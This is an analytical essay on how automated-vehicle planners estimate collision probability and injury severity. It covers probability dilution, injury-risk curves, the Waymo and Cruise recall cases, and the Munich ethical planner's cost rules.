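NASA's collision-avoidance team uses a low fixed limit on the computed probability. For a head-on collision, the small-target formula gives the chance that the computed probability exceeds a limit *T*:

$$P(\text{detection}) \approx 1 - \frac{2TS^2}{R^2}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the chance is zero. Balch and colleagues report that NASA's limit for high-risk events is 0.00044. At that limit, the operator detects 91 percent of impending collisions when *S* is 10 times *R*, 65 percent at 20 times, and none above about 34 times. With a lower limit, the operator would detect more, but the share would still depend on the quality of the data. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, applies the same reasoning to 2021 to 2024 tracking records of three NASA missions. At the common limit of 0.0001, it calculates average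 detection rates of 39, 70 and 71 percent.

The overlap rule detects far more, but it also requires many more manoeuvres. Hejduk, Snow and Newman tested a version with 95 percent regions on about 11,000 past encounters of NASA spacecraft in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. One day before closest approach, it would have required 335 manoeuvres, compared with 33 under the 0.0001 limit. A compromise is to reduce the uncertainty used in the calculation until the probability peaks, then use that peak. In the example above, this would give 0.015 for any *S* beyond 3.5 metres. The compromise roughly doubled the number of manoeuvres required under the 0.0001 limit.

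Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low, diluted probability is no evidence of safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has checked. They still recommend that operators not manoeuvre in such cases, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and operators already accept the danger from debris too small to track, which accounts for an estimated 95 percent or so of potential collisions. The argument about debris doesn't apply to cars, whose sensors can detect most of the people they might hit. But the drawbacks of manoeuvring still matter, because a car that braked for every overlap of uncertain positions would hardly move in a busy street.

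### Two replies

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) argue in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* that the fault lies in the Bayesian calculation and that using a confidence distribution instead avoids it. They simulated two satellites with a combined radius of 2.00 that would just collide, passing at a distance of 1.99, and generated 100,000 sets of measurements for each noise level. The Bayesian calculation gave a higher probability of a miss as the noise grew. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95 percent confidence to a miss in only about 5 percent of the datasets.

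The alternative is to calculate how often errors of the stated size would produce an estimate at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly *R*. They call this frequency the confidence in a collision. In their example, the estimated distance is 5.00 and *S* is 2.50, which gives a confidence of 0.22 and a standard collision probability of just under 0.05.

A planner could use the 0.22 confidence as a warning but could not multiply it by a harm value, because it isn't an estimate of how often such encounters end in a collision. When the data are extremely noisy, this confidence averages about 0.5 whether or not a collision is coming, so multiplying it by harm would assign an enormous computed risk to anyone the sensors could barely see.

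Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that confidence distributions are reliable only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2". If the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 tends to receive high confidence. They concede that a collision is a one-sided claim, so the method works for Cunen and colleagues' purpose. It may not work for a planner that assigns different severities to different points of impact, because that planner needs claims about where contact happens as well as whether it does.

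The Bayesian reply, as Morris and colleagues explain, is that the standard collision probability is correct if every relative position was equally likely before anyone looked at the tracking data. This assumption is called a uniform prior. Suppose pedestrians are spread evenly over a very large square, and a system locates them with an *S* of 10 metres. Of those whose estimated position is 5 metres from a given point, 0.44 percent are actually within 1 metre of it, so the diluted probability is correct in this case.

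Both tests are fair, but they measure different things. Cunen and colleagues look only at encounters that end in a collision and check what the system computes for them. The Bayesian takes all encounters with the same estimate and checks how many end in a collision. With very poor data, a system can do well on the second test and badly on the first, as does the system described earlier that gives every encounter a probability of 0.01.

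The Bayesian reply also depends on the prior. Pedestrians gather at kerbs and crossings, and drivers keep to lanes, so a uniform prior is wrong for most streets. The error matters most when the sensors locate someone poorly, because the prior then largely determines the answer, and that is also when dilution is worst. Martin accepts that false confidence is no concern when a genuine prior is available. Morris and colleagues tried to estimate a prior from data on the Hubble Space Telescope, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. Developers of automated vehicles are in a better position to find a genuine prior than satellite operators, because their cars observe where people walk every day.

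### A simulated robot in a corridor

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) looked for dilution in a robot's motion planner. They simulated a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second, which had to travel 36 metres along a bare corridor while pedestrians walked past it and across its path. Twenty times a second, the planner tried 400 variations of its commands for the next two seconds, penalised those with a high collision probability and averaged the rest.

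The researchers deliberately misstated the uncertainty about where the pedestrians would go and about where the robot itself was (localisation). They ran every combination of understated and overstated uncertainty in three densities of crowd, at least 100 times each. In the results below, predicted risk is the average collision probability for the next time step, and the observed rate is the share of time steps in which the robot's centre was within 0.8 metres of a person's centre. Success means only that the robot reached the goal area.

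| Crowd | Stated prediction uncertainty | Stated localisation uncertainty | Predicted risk | Observed rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Too low | Too low | 0.05% | 1.39% | 99.10% |
| Sparse | Too low | Too high | 0.02% | 0.98% | 99.10% |
| Sparse | Too high | Too low | 0.89% | 1.61% | 99.10% |
| Sparse | Too high | Too high | 0.32% | 0.88% | 98.04% |
| Medium | Too low | Too low | 0.07% | 3.12% | 99.09% |
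| Medium | Too low | Too high | 0.04% | 3.57% | 83.74% |
| Medium | Too high | Too low | 1.12% | 2.46% | 98.75% |
| Medium | Too high | Too high | 0.67% | 3.87% | 91.35% |
| Dense | Too low | Too low | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.72% |
| Dense | Too low | Too high | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.25% |
| Dense | Too high | Too low | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.41% |
| Dense | Too high | Too high | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.33% |

The main result is in the last two rows. When prediction uncertainty was already too high, inflating localisation uncertainty too cut the success rate from 95.41 to 67.33 percent, while the average predicted risk fell from 1.59 to 0.76 percent. The robot also sped up, from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, meaning that inflating both uncertainties spread the probability so thinly that the predicted risk of dangerous paths fell below the planner's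 limit. That limit is unclear, because their definition allows a collision probability of up to 5 percent at each step, but their printed rejection rule discards a path only above 95 percent.

Dilution is a plausible explanation, but it fits the rest of the table less well. The lowest success rate, 47.25 percent, occurred when stated prediction uncertainty was too low, so two inflated uncertainties combined can't be the whole cause. The common factor is the localisation setting, which the researchers changed by altering the motion-noise parameters of the localisation filter. This can change the robot's estimated position as well as the uncertainty of that estimate. With their standard settings, which lie between the extremes, success in the dense crowd was 78 percent. Some robots may have got lost, but the table doesn't give reasons for the failures.

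The way the planner adds up risk may also contribute. According to the published formulas, it counts overlap only inside a box around the robot's candidate positions, and for the next time step that box is barely larger than the collision area. Greater localisation uncertainty moves some of the robot's probability outside the box, where the planner doesn't count it. This almost always lowers the computed risk, even where the greater uncertainty would raise it in a complete calculation. In all six pairs of rows in the table, inflating localisation uncertainty lowered the predicted risk.

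### Predicted risk and observed collisions

Predicted risk is below the observed rate in all 12 rows, by factors from 1.8 to about 130, even when the planner's inputs were underconfident. This does not by itself show that the planner was overconfident about collisions, because the two columns describe different events. The planner computes the probability that a person's centre lies inside a square with sides of 0.8 metres, centred on the robot. The scoring counts a collision whenever the centres are less than 0.8 metres apart, which gives a circle with π times the area. The square lies entirely inside this circle, since its corners are only 0.57 metres from the centre, although Serfling and colleagues call the square a conservative overestimate.

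If people were equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, perfect predictions would appear too low by a factor of about 3.1. That could explain four rows of the table. All four had inflated prediction uncertainty, combined with localisation uncertainty that was too low or, in the sparse crowd, too high. The true factor could be much larger, because a robot that avoids people will often pass one at 0.7 metres and rarely at 0.4. The table therefore can't show how badly calibrated the planner was. The paper's two forecast scores, the Brier score and log loss, use the same mismatched definition.

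The averages also leave out every run in which the robot failed to reach its goal, and in the worst row those were more than half of the runs. A prediction for the next time step is only 0.05 seconds ahead, so we can learn little from the comparison about the two-second predictions that the planner used to choose its path.

### The freezing robot

Too much stated uncertainty can also make a planner too cautious. If each person's predicted positions spread across the whole corridor, every path forward looks dangerous and the robot stops. Serfling and colleagues, who credit the name "freezing robot" to Trautman and Krause (2010), report this effect when prediction uncertainty was too high and localisation uncertainty too low. In the medium crowd, the robot then took 63 seconds on average, compared with 46 when both were too low. It still reached the goal in almost every run, so "slowing" would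 be more accurate than "freezing".

Freezing and dilution can occur at different points on the same curve. Suppose a planner rejects any path with a collision probability above 0.01. In the table for *R* = 1 metre and *D* = 5 metres, it accepts the path when *S* is 2 metres, rejects it at 3.5 metres and accepts it again at 10 metres. A developer who saw the planner start rejecting the path at 3.5 metres might reasonably conclude that adding still more uncertainty would be safe.

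The corridor study is weak evidence about how often this happens to cars. It simulated one planner with artificial errors, in a corridor whose lack of landmarks made localisation unusually hard. As noted earlier, an error in a car's own position also matters less for avoiding moving road users. But speed makes the car's problem harder, because the robot can stop almost at once, whereas a car travelling at 12 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 10 metres and 1.7 seconds. The car therefore has to act on predictions well over a second ahead, when the spread of possible positions is much wider than at the next time step.

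## How the system estimates injury

Even with a perfect collision probability, the software still needs a harm value to calculate risk. To compute this value, it estimates how violent the impact would be and then how often an impact that violent causes serious injury.

### The injury scale

Crash researchers grade each injury mainly by its threat to life, using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A broken thigh bone usually counts as a 3. Because MAIS3+ depends only on the worst injury, it covers both someone whose only serious injury is a broken thigh bone and someone who dies of head injuries.

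Geisslinger and colleagues base the harm value on MAIS3+ and deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury. This keeps a contested question out of the software. But a collision that nearly always breaks a leg has almost the same harm value as one that nearly always kills, so the harm value gives the planner no basis for choosing the broken leg.

### Delta-v

Delta-v is the change in a road user's velocity caused by the impact. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, whose directions of travel differ by an angle α, Geisslinger and colleagues compute A's delta-v from *u*, the speed of one relative to the other:

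$$u^2 = v_B^2+v_A^2-2v_Bv_A\cos\alpha, \qquad \Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B}$$

The second formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two bodies move off together after the impact, and it means that the lighter body undergoes most of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 12 m/s, the pedestrian's delta-v is

$$\frac{1500}{1575}\times 12 \approx 11.4\ \text{m/s}$$

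The car's own velocity changes by only 0.6 m/s, so its occupants are in little danger from the impact itself.

Direction matters a great deal when both the car and the other road user are moving. Suppose the same car, still at 12 m/s, hits a cyclist riding at 5 m/s who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her delta-v is 6.6 m/s if she is riding in the same direction as the car, 12.3 m/s if she is crossing its path at a right angle, and 16.0 m/s if she is riding straight at it. If the system predicts her heading wrongly, it therefore gets the harm value wrong as well as the collision probability.

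The mass of the car has little effect on a pedestrian's delta-v. Replacing the 1,500 kg car with a 2,500 kg one raises it only from 11.4 to 11.7 m/s, so the formula rates a small hatchback and a heavy SUV as almost equally dangerous. The formula leaves out the height of the vehicle's front, which affects whether the car first hits the pedestrian's legs or chest.

### From delta-v to a probability of injury

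An injury risk function converts delta-v into a probability. Geisslinger and colleagues use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here *H* is the harm value, and the three coefficients come from crash records. The baseline *c*<sub>0</sub> sets how violent an impact has to be before serious injury becomes likely, the speed coefficient *c*<sub>1</sub> sets how steeply the risk rises, and *c*<sub>area</sub> adjusts for the part of the vehicle involved. The model uses one fitted curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected road users, including both pedestrians and cyclists.

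The effect of an error is easiest to see in the odds, the probability of serious injury divided by the probability of avoiding it:

$$\frac{H}{1-H}=e^{\,c_1\Delta v+c_{\text{area}}-c_0}$$

If the true delta-v is higher than the estimate by *d*, the exponent grows by *c*<sub>1</sub>*d*, so the true odds are the estimated odds multiplied by exp(*c*<sub>1</sub>*d*). With an invented *c*<sub>1</sub> of 0.4 per m/s, an error of 1 m/s changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, and an error of 3 m/s by a factor of 3.3.

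In the example from the start, the pedestrian's harm value was 0.10 and the cyclist's was 0.50. A curve with *c*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4, *c*<sub>0</sub> = 4.8 and no area term gives those values at delta-vs of 6.5 and 12 m/s. The pedestrian's 6.5 m/s is about right if the car, starting at 12 m/s, brakes at 7 m/s² for 7 metres before it reaches her. The result changes quickly with that distance:

| Braking distance before impact | Impact speed | Pedestrian's delta-v | Harm value |
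|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 7.7 m/s | 7.4 m/s | 0.14 |
| 7 m | 6.8 m/s | 6.5 m/s | 0.10 |
| 8 m | 5.7 m/s | 5.4 m/s | 0.07 |

If the pedestrian is really one metre further away than the system estimates, and her collision probability is still 0.30, her risk is 0.0199, just below the cyclist's 0.020, so the car should have braked in its lane. Overestimating the pedestrian's delta-v by about 1.1 m/s is enough to cause the wrong choice, whereas the cyclist's delta-v would have to be 2.7 m/s too low. An error multiplies a small harm value by almost the full exp(*c*<sub>1</sub>*d*), but a value that is already 0.50 grows by a smaller factor because it cannot exceed 1.

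Random errors in speed don't cancel out either. Suppose the pedestrian's delta-v is equally likely to be 3.5 or 9.5 m/s. The curve gives a harm of 0.10 at the average speed of 6.5 m/s, but the harms at the two possible speeds are 0.03 and 0.27, which average 0.15. The same spread around the cyclist's 12 m/s leaves her average harm at 0.50. A planner that uses only its best estimate of speed would therefore understate the expected harm to the pedestrian by a third and get the cyclist's right. Tolksdorf and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging severity over the predicted distribution of the other vehicle's speed.

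### Where the curves come from

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a sample of police-reported crashes collected by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. They made the impact areas on the two sides of the car symmetrical to reduce a bias against front-seat passengers. This bias could arise because the passenger seat is often empty, so impacts on that side look less harmful in the records.

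Police reports cover many crashes, but an officer at the roadside can't make a medical diagnosis and usually records injuries in a few broad categories. Grades on the Abbreviated Injury Scale require medical records, so fitting a MAIS3+ curve to police data requires converting between the two scales, which adds error. Police also seldom know the exact impact speed. In-depth studies send investigators to reconstruct the speed and collect medical details, but this is expensive, so their samples are much smaller.

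Both kinds of data tend to contain too large a share of severe crashes, because people often don't report a collision that causes only bruises. If severe cases are five times as likely as mild ones to enter the sample at every speed, the odds of severe injury in the sample are five times too high. This changes *c*<sub>0</sub> in the logistic curve by ln 5, about 1.6, and doesn't affect *c*<sub>1</sub>. The curve then gives 0.36 when the true harm value is 0.10, and 0.83 when it is 0.50.

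This bias can change the planner's choice because it raises the smaller value more. If the pedestrian's collision probability were 0.15, the true risks would be 0.015 for her and 0.020 for the cyclist, so the car should brake. The biased curve gives risks of 0.054 and 0.033, so the car swerves towards the cyclist.

Early pedestrian studies included a disproportionate number of severe cases. Later researchers, including Rosén and Sander (2009) and Tefft (2013), corrected for this bias by giving those cases less weight, which lowers the estimated risk at a given speed. A developer who uses a risk curve from the older studies may therefore overestimate pedestrian injuries considerably.

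Small samples cause a different problem. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, reproduce results from a British project that investigated about 500 crashes a year from 2000. Only 108 of the crashes involved pedestrians:

| Impact speed (km/h) | Slight injury | Severe injury | Fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 100% | – | – |
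| 10–20 | 60% | 40% | – |
| 20–30 | 67% | 33% | – |
| 30–40 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| 40–50 | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| 50–60 | – | 89% | 11% |
| Over 60 | – | 50% | 50% |

The share of people killed falls from 13 percent at 40–50 km/h to 11 percent at 50–60 km/h, which is surely chance. Some 85 percent of the impacts were below 50 km/h, so the two fastest bands contain only about 16 people. The 11 percent is therefore probably one death among nine people, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 48 percent. Fitting a smooth curve through all the bands gives steadier estimates, but it assumes that the risk follows that shape.

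Pickering and Burnham's discussion also shows how easily crash statistics can mislead. They treat two figures as matching even though the figures measure different things. The 31.7 percent they cite from Tefft is the share of severe injuries that occurred at impact speeds below 32 km/h. The 33 percent in the table is the share of people hit at 20–30 km/h who suffered severe injuries, because each row of the table adds up to 100 percent.

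The share of severe injuries that happen at a given speed can be very different from the risk of severe injury at that speed. If cars hit 1,000 people at low speed and severely injure 50 of them, and hit 200 at higher speed and severely injure 100, a third of the severe injuries happen at low speed. But the risk at low speed, which is the number a planner needs, is only 5 percent.

The estimate also depends on how speed is defined. Pickering and Burnham show one fatality curve based on impact speed and another based on travelling speed, and note that the two differ because drivers usually brake before they hit someone. A driver travelling at 50 km/h may hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h. If a planner enters its predicted impact speed into a curve for travelling speed, the harm value will be too low.

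### The average person and the person ahead

A harm value is an average over the people in the crash records, and the person in front of the car may be much frailer or more robust than that average. Suppose a certain impact seriously injures 10 percent of younger adults and 30 percent of older ones, and a quarter of the people whom cars hit are older. A model that ignores age estimates a 15 percent risk for everyone. This matches the overall injury rate, so the model is calibrated for the whole population, but its estimate is too high for younger adults and half the true risk for older ones.

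Pickering and Burnham say a pedestrian's injuries depend mainly on age, vehicle type and impact speed, but they hold age and vehicle type constant to simplify both the modelling and the ethics. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, gender and quality of life, citing ethics committees and the law in many countries.

The case for equal treatment is strong. If everything else were equal, a planner that used age to predict injury would always steer towards the younger person, even if it gave every life equal weight, because younger bodies usually withstand an impact better. A planner that took helmets into account would likewise steer towards a cyclist wearing one and away from a cyclist without one, which penalises people for protecting themselves. The car would also have to guess ages from camera images, and those guesses could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

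Using the same harm value for everyone doesn't protect everyone equally. Suppose the planner rejects a trajectory if it puts any one person at a risk above 0.01. With a collision probability of 0.05 and the average harm value of 0.15, the estimated risk is 0.0075, so the planner accepts the trajectory. If the person is older and their correct harm value is 0.30, the true risk is 0.015, which is above the limit.

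One compromise is to give everyone the harm value of a frail person, in this case 0.30. The car then treats all pedestrians alike and keeps further away from each of them. But it also overestimates the harm to most of them, which could distort its choices between pedestrians and people in cars. The compromise probably makes more sense for choosing a speed on a street full of people than for choosing which of two people to endanger.

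A person lying in the road faces different injuries from a person standing, and nobody would call it discrimination if the car took that into account. An injury-risk curve fitted to people who were standing when a car hit them may be wrong for someone lying down.

### Planners that score severity in other units

Some planners don't use a probability of injury at all. Pickering and Burnham's design from 2022 compares hitting pedestrians with hitting a rigid barrier. It rates the pedestrians' injuries by impact speed and the occupants' by how far the front of the car crumples. Because a detailed crash simulation is too slow to run on the road, they replaced a simulated 2010 Toyota Yaris with a mass on a spring. The peak deformation is then

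$$\delta = v\sqrt{m/k}$$

where *v* is the impact speed, *m* the mass of the loaded car and *k* the stiffness of its front. In a 35 mph (56 km/h) barrier test this gives 0.584 metres, compared with 0.5625 in the detailed simulation, an error of about 4 percent.

The physics is therefore a reasonable approximation. Putting deformation and pedestrian impact speed on one scale is harder. The design divides each into five levels, scored 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, with values in between for intermediate impacts, and multiplies the score by the number of people. The middle level, scored 36, corresponds to a deformation of about 0.58 metres for occupants and an impact speed of about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h) for pedestrians. In the British table, everyone hit at 50–60 km/h suffered a severe or fatal injury. Yet Pickering and Burnham regard deformation below 0.59 metres as low risk for occupants, because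 the passenger compartment stays intact.

In one example, a car with two occupants brakes from 20 m/s but will still hit either a barrier or two pedestrians at 17.32 m/s (62 km/h). By the example's formulas, hitting the barrier would crumple the car by 0.69 metres and have a cost of about 417 per occupant, compared with about 238 per pedestrian if the car hit them instead. A planner that minimises total cost would therefore steer into the pedestrians. More accurate physics would do little to change this result, because it comes from the costs that the designers chose.

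Tolksdorf and colleagues' risk model of 2026 uses kinetic energy. For an automated vehicle with mass *m*<sub>e</sub> and speed *v*<sub>e</sub> that drives into the side of another vehicle with mass *m*<sub>o</sub>, the severity is

$$s = w\,\frac{m_e m_o}{2(m_e+m_o)}\,v_e^2$$

where *w* is a weight for the parts of the vehicles that collide. In their example they set the weight to 20 for an impact between the front of one vehicle and the middle of the other, 5 for front to front and 1 for front to rear. The formula changes with the type of collision. It uses *v*<sub>e</sub>² + *v*<sub>o</sub>² for a head-on collision, where *v*<sub>o</sub> is the other vehicle's speed, and *v*<sub>e</sub>² − *v*<sub>o</sub>² when the automated vehicle runs into the back of the other.

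Those expressions estimate the severity of an impact poorly. For vehicles travelling at 15 and 5 m/s, they give 250 for a head-on collision and 200 for a rear-end one, so before weighting the head-on collision counts only 1.25 times as much. It should count four times as much, because the energy available to cause damage depends on the square of the closing speed, which is 20 m/s in the head-on collision and 10 m/s in the rear-end one (400 against 100 when squared).

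Energy would be even more misleading if a developer applied it to pedestrians without new weights. When a 1,500 kg car at 12 m/s hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the severity before weighting is about 5,100 joules, compared with 54,000 joules when it hits a stationary car of the same mass. Yet the pedestrian's delta-v is 11.4 m/s, while that of the struck car's occupants is only 6 m/s. Tolksdorf and colleagues demonstrate the model only for two vehicles and suggest that others could replace its severity function with a more accurate one.

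Energy and hand-set costs are also hard to calibrate. Researchers can check a harm value of 0.10 against the share of similar impacts that cause serious injury, but they can't use injury records to confirm that an impact should have a cost of 576 or a weight of 20.

### The utility pole

A wrong estimate of consequences contributed to a Waymo crash in Phoenix on 21 May 2024. A car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alleyway when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that were all necessary for such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and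 it had no other objects near it that the car would avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score or explain how the planner uses it. The score is probably meant to keep the car from braking hard for things it can safely touch, such as leaves or a plastic bag. If the planner multiplies a score like this by a collision probability, a very low score keeps the estimated risk low even when the collision is certain. In that case, a more accurate collision probability would not have stopped the car from hitting the pole.

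The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the update corrects an error in how the software assigns the low score, though the recall filing doesn't describe the score as a mistake. Waymo also added the missing road edges to its map. The last of the four conditions suggests that the fault could go unnoticed because the car, in avoiding any other object near a pole, also passed the pole safely.

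### The Cruise crash

A much worse misjudgment followed a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later released an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its scattered timings into a single sequence:

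| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
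| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Between the two stops the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The software's response to a collision depended on who was involved and on the location and "perceived severity" of the impact, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). In the collision that led to the recall, the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car, so it pulled over when it should have stopped and stayed still. Exponent traced the error to an inaccurate track that put the pedestrian in the wrong place. A map error also kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move.

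The car responded wrongly because its software misjudged where the pedestrian was and what kind of impact had occurred. The software had also classified her only intermittently just before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect the car's response afterwards, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Koopman adds that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

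The case also exposes a limit of delta-v, which measures only the first impact and leaves out the wheel running over her and the dragging. A planner that considers only the first impact cannot represent the extra harm of moving off afterwards, and a system that has lost track of the person treats the road ahead as clear.

The two analyses differ on how avoidable the first impact was. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman emphasises Exponent's finding that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking somewhat later could still have reduced her injuries, though Exponent did not calculate by how much. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also predicted paths for them both that were consistent with a collision, but it checked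 such paths only for conflicts with the car's own path.

NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and in November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driving systems. Cruise stated that the updated version would have kept the car stationary after this impact. Koopman argues more broadly that a car should not move again without at least a remote operator's approval if it has recently tracked a pedestrian, has probably hit her and can no longer locate her. Cruise's remote staff connected only after the car had started to pull over.

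## How the estimates enter a moral choice

A planner can use collision probabilities and harm values to choose a trajectory in several ways. The car in the running example minimises total risk, but a planner could also try to share danger more evenly, or to avoid the worst injuries even when they are unlikely. These rules can lead to different choices from the same estimates. They also rely on different parts of those estimates, so an error that makes no difference under one rule can change who gets hurt under another.

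### The Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues, whose harm curve the previous section described, combined several such rules in a planner they developed at the Technical University of Munich. They published its final form in 2023 and presented it as the first ethical trajectory planner to follow the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group. Its equations, test results and code are public, and later researchers have criticised it and proposed alternatives.

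The planner generates many candidate trajectories by combining different speeds with different positions across the road, and estimates every road user's risk on each one. It sets aside trajectories that are physically impossible, lead into a collision or exceed a risk limit. It then selects the remaining trajectory with the lowest cost, and repeats the process at the next time step. Geisslinger's (2024) dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the planner in more detail. Geisslinger settled on two-second trajectories because longer ones took more computing time without a significant improvement.

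In ordinary driving, the cost also includes comfort and progress towards the destination. For *n* road users with risks *R*<sub>i</sub> and harm values *H*<sub>i</sub>, the risk part is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

where each *w* is a weight and the four terms are

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \quad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|, \quad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \quad J_R=\sum_i r_i R_i$$

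*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, so minimising it also minimises total risk. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference between two people's risks, which is lowest when everyone faces the same risk. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm value among the possible collisions, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It follows the maximin rule, which makes the worst possible outcome as mild as possible. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this rule to the philosopher John Rawls. *J*<sub>R</sub> gives less weight to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger.

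Geisslinger combines the rules because each can give an unacceptable answer by itself. Suppose one option gives one person a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1.0 and leaves a second person safe, while another gives each of them a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6. Minimising total risk favours the first option, with a total of 0.50 against 0.60, even though one person bears all the risk. The equality rule would favour certain maximum harm to two people over a 10 percent chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them. The greatest-harm rule would accept certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to avoid a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1.0 to each person, even though this raises the total risk from 1.0 to 1.1.

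### The rules applied to the running example

In the running example, braking in lane gives the pedestrian a collision probability of 0.30 and a harm value of 0.10, while swerving gives the cyclist 0.04 and 0.50. Leaving out the car's occupants, and with γ = 1, the terms are:

| Term | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk (*J*<sub>B</sub>) | 0.015 | 0.010 | Swerving |
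| Equality (*J*<sub>E</sub>) | 0.030 | 0.020 | Swerving |
| Greatest harm (*J*<sub>M</sub>) | 0.10 | 0.50 | Braking |

The total-risk and equality rules always agree when each option endangers only one person, because the difference between the two people's risks is then equal to the endangered person's risk. The greatest-harm rule favours braking because the worst possible impact under braking has a harm value of only 0.10.

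If the three terms have equal weights, the choice depends on the exponent γ:

| Exponent γ | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.530 | Brake |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.155 | Brake |
| 6 | 0.0450 | 0.0456 | Brake |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.038 | Swerve |

*J*<sub>M</sub> leaves out collision probabilities, which are usually low, so Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the exponent to keep it from being much larger than the other terms. The dissertation describes the exponent as an empirical factor that brings the average greatest-harm cost into a range similar to theirs. The exponent is therefore not a moral judgment, yet here it determines whether the car endangers the pedestrian or the cyclist. A high exponent also magnifies errors in the harm value. At an exponent of 6, lowering the cyclist's harm value from 0.50 to 0.49 is enough to make the planner swerve. At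 an exponent of 3, it would have to fall to about 0.30.

The choice can even depend on people who are in no danger. Geisslinger and colleagues made *J*<sub>B</sub> and *J*<sub>E</sub> averages so that the costs would not depend on the number of road users. But *J*<sub>M</sub> is a maximum, so adding people who are safe doesn't lower it. With an exponent of 7, the planner swerves if it detects only the pedestrian and the cyclist. If it also detects two people on the far pavement whom neither option endangers, the two averages halve, *J*<sub>M</sub> stays the same, and the planner brakes. Two false detections there would have the same effect.

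### Responsibility

The responsibility term reduces a person's contribution to total risk from *R*<sub>i</sub> to (1 − *r*<sub>i</sub>)*R*<sub>i</sub>, where *r*<sub>i</sub> ranges from 0 to just below 1, so a responsible person's risk always counts to some degree. A misprint in the 2022 preprint's cost formula makes the total-risk term cancel out, although the accompanying text describes the responsibility term correctly. The preprint also omits the division by *n*. Without that division, the planner could lower its computed cost by increasing a responsible person's risk. Geisslinger points out this problem in the dissertation and corrects it.

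A road user can be responsible for a collision because they broke a traffic rule, had more room to avoid it (as when one car runs into the back of another), or are driving a heavy vehicle that brings more danger into traffic. To detect rule violations, the planner computes the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. A predicted collision outside that area is either impossible or the road user's responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that assigning responsibility this way will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated vehicles that they know will stop, though Geisslinger concedes that people could see it as punishment.

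Suppose the pedestrian in the running example steps out where she has no right of way. If her *r* is above one third, her contribution to total risk falls below the cyclist's, so the total-risk term favours braking. But the equality term still uses her full risk, so with equal weights the two terms together favour swerving for any *r* below 1.

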